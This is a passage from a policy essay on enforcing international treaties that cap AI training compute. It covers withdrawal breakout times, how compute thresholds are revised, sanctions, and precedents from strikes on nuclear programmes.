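
*breakout time = remaining notice + construction time + training time*

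When the chips are already installed, construction time is zero. The table shows the training time on H100s at 40% of their top speed, assuming that all the chips can work together. The last column shows the most chips a country could keep if each run had to take at least a year.

| Training run | 100,000 H100s | Two million H100s | Most H100s for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 21 minutes | 80 |
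| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 35 hours | 8,000 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 8 years | 5 months | 800,000 |

Nobody knows which of the training runs in the table, if any, would produce superintelligence. For the two smaller runs, almost all the warning would come from the notice period, which a government can ignore, as North Korea did in 2003. A country with 100,000 H100s that started training on the day it gave notice could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in Finke's four months, which is 400 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

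Limiting what a country holds is more reliable than asking it to give notice before withdrawing. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran restricted its centrifuges and enriched uranium so that producing enough material for one bomb would take about a year instead of two or three months. An equivalent limit on chips would be feasible if training became dangerous at 10²⁸ FLOP, but at 10²⁴ FLOP a country could keep only 80 H100s and would have to switch off nearly all its existing AI services.

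Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, to remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. It would then have to build a data centre and obtain chips before it could train a large model. They admit that this goes beyond any withdrawal clause they could find. A government that believed its supreme interests were in danger would be unlikely to comply. They also mention ways to make departure harder in advance, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. The switches would have to withstand tampering by the government that held the chips, and an enemy might use them during an unrelated crisis.

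Withdrawal is a smaller problem under a tiered treaty than under a prohibition. If the chip controls had worked, a lower-tier state would have few chips when it left, and upper-tier states would have little reason to leave. A prohibition places its heaviest burden on the countries with the most chips, which could also break out fastest.

### Changing the threshold

Better training methods weaken a fixed compute threshold, so someone must have the power to lower it. Scher and colleagues would have their technical body test newly trained models to measure how much capability a given amount of compute now provides. The body's director could make a 30-day emergency change, as in the If Anyone Builds It draft, but only the United States and China together could keep it in force after that.

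Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But it also makes the limits harder to tighten, so a country that wants more powerful AI only has to veto every revision.

An automatic schedule would avoid the veto. For example, the limit could fall by two-thirds each year to match a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. After five years, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have fallen to about 4 × 10²¹. But the assumed rate may be wrong. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, developers could by then train models that would have needed 32 times the original limit at the start. If it rose only 1.5-fold, the limit would be 32 times stricter than intended. A falling limit also becomes harder to police, since sixteen unmonitored H100s could reach 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in about three days.

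Formal amendments are slower still, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has never had one. The Montreal Protocol lets members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, provided majorities of both richer and poorer countries agree. The change binds every member after about six months, including those that voted against it. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The United States took six years to ratify the 2016 amendment on refrigerants. If the compute needed for a given AI ability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of more than 700 over those six years.

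A better rule would lower the threshold on a schedule based on test results unless the council agreed to stop the reductions. Either leading state could then insist on caution, and inaction would not weaken the limit. However, one of them might keep the reductions going mainly to hurt the other's companies.

Mistakes in revising the threshold would matter less under a tiered treaty with a high threshold meant to rise with the frontier than under a prohibition. If the tiered treaty's threshold were raised late, more companies than necessary would need approval. A late revision under a prohibition could allow a model that the treaty was meant to prevent.

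### From complaints to sanctions

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Five days is still a long time, because a large declared site could complete a forbidden training run in less than two days. The Executive Council could then demand extra monitoring, order the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

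Sanctions have a mixed record. They failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, but they helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear agreement, which lifted most of them. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran then expanded its enrichment. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, with 23 of its 35 members in favour, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto new sanctions in the Council.

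Refusing to sell chips is a more targeted penalty, because it directly limits what the violator can build next. But it doesn't affect the chips the country already has. To stop their use, other states would have to persuade the government to switch them off, or else sabotage or destroy the chips themselves.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Scher and colleagues would allow sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. The attacking state would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Attacks on nuclear programmes since 1981 show what sabotage and strikes can achieve.

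| Attack | What it achieved | What it did not achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | Destroyed a reactor before it began operating | Iraq expanded its secret work on enrichment |
| US-led coalition on Iraq, 1991 | Damaged known sites and led to intrusive inspections | Bombers missed important sites that inspectors found later |
| United States and Britain on Iraq, 1998 | Damaged military and industrial sites | Inspectors did not return for almost four years |
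| Israel on Syria, 2007 | Destroyed a suspected reactor that Syria never rebuilt | Syria did not fully explain its nuclear work |
| Stuxnet computer worm on Iran, about 2010 | Broke roughly 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them and went on enriching |
| Israel and United States on Iran, June 2025 | Badly damaged the main enrichment sites | Inspectors lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium |
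| United States and Israel on Iran, 2026 | Hit the Natanz site again | Inspectors still had no access, and calls to leave the treaty grew |

The June 2025 strikes on Iran destroyed equipment but left other governments knowing less about what remained. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level used in bombs. American estimates of how long the strikes delayed its programme ranged from a few months to two years. In September 2026, IAEA director Rafael Grossi said inspectors had done no checks on the ground in Iran for more than six months, Infobae reported. He has also said that only a nuclear war could destroy Iran's nuclear capability, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*.

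Attacks on nuclear programmes had the clearest effect when they hit single reactors, which were large, fragile and hard to replace, although in Iraq the work then moved elsewhere. They were less effective against centrifuges, which Iran could make itself and install underground. A frontier data centre is more like a reactor, especially if its owner has to import the chips, so a strike followed by a ban on chip sales could cause a long delay. A cluster of 160 chips is easier to hide than a centrifuge plant, and a copy of a finished model is even easier to hide, so force is a more plausible way to enforce a high training limit than a low one.

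### Enforcing against the United States or China

None of the countries in that table had nuclear weapons. Nobody could safely bomb data centres in the United States or China, and both countries can veto Security Council action. Critics can therefore argue that a treaty could be enforced only against countries that matter less.

Powerful states sometimes give in to penalties short of force. In an example from Barrett, the United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002 and lost the resulting case at the World Trade Organization. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that had decided the previous presidential election. President George W. Bush removed the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The threat was credible because the rules allowed it and the EU was willing to carry it out. But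 the steel tariffs had lasted about 21 months, and a country that broke an AI treaty for that long could complete many training runs.

The United States and China could also threaten to resume training if the other cheated. The Soviet Union and the United States relied on similar threats in their arms treaties, which sometimes failed. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it, and the treaty collapsed. For AI, the threat is credible if each country mainly fears falling behind. It is less credible if both believe superintelligence would destroy them whoever built it, because resuming would add to the danger.

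Sabotage might fill the gap, as supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction propose, but it could escalate conflict between nuclear powers. Finke assumes that neither side could halt the other's development and that reputation would be the main reason to comply. Concern for reputation may be enough to discourage small violations that other governments would probably discover, but it is a weak safeguard against a leader who thinks one secret project could win a permanent advantage.

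A tiered treaty mostly avoids this problem because its upper tier would enforce the rules against weaker states, as the nuclear powers have done. This makes enforcement easier but also causes the resentment now evident in Iran's parliament. A prohibition must also restrain the United States and China, so it depends much more on each continuing to believe it is safer inside the treaty than outside.
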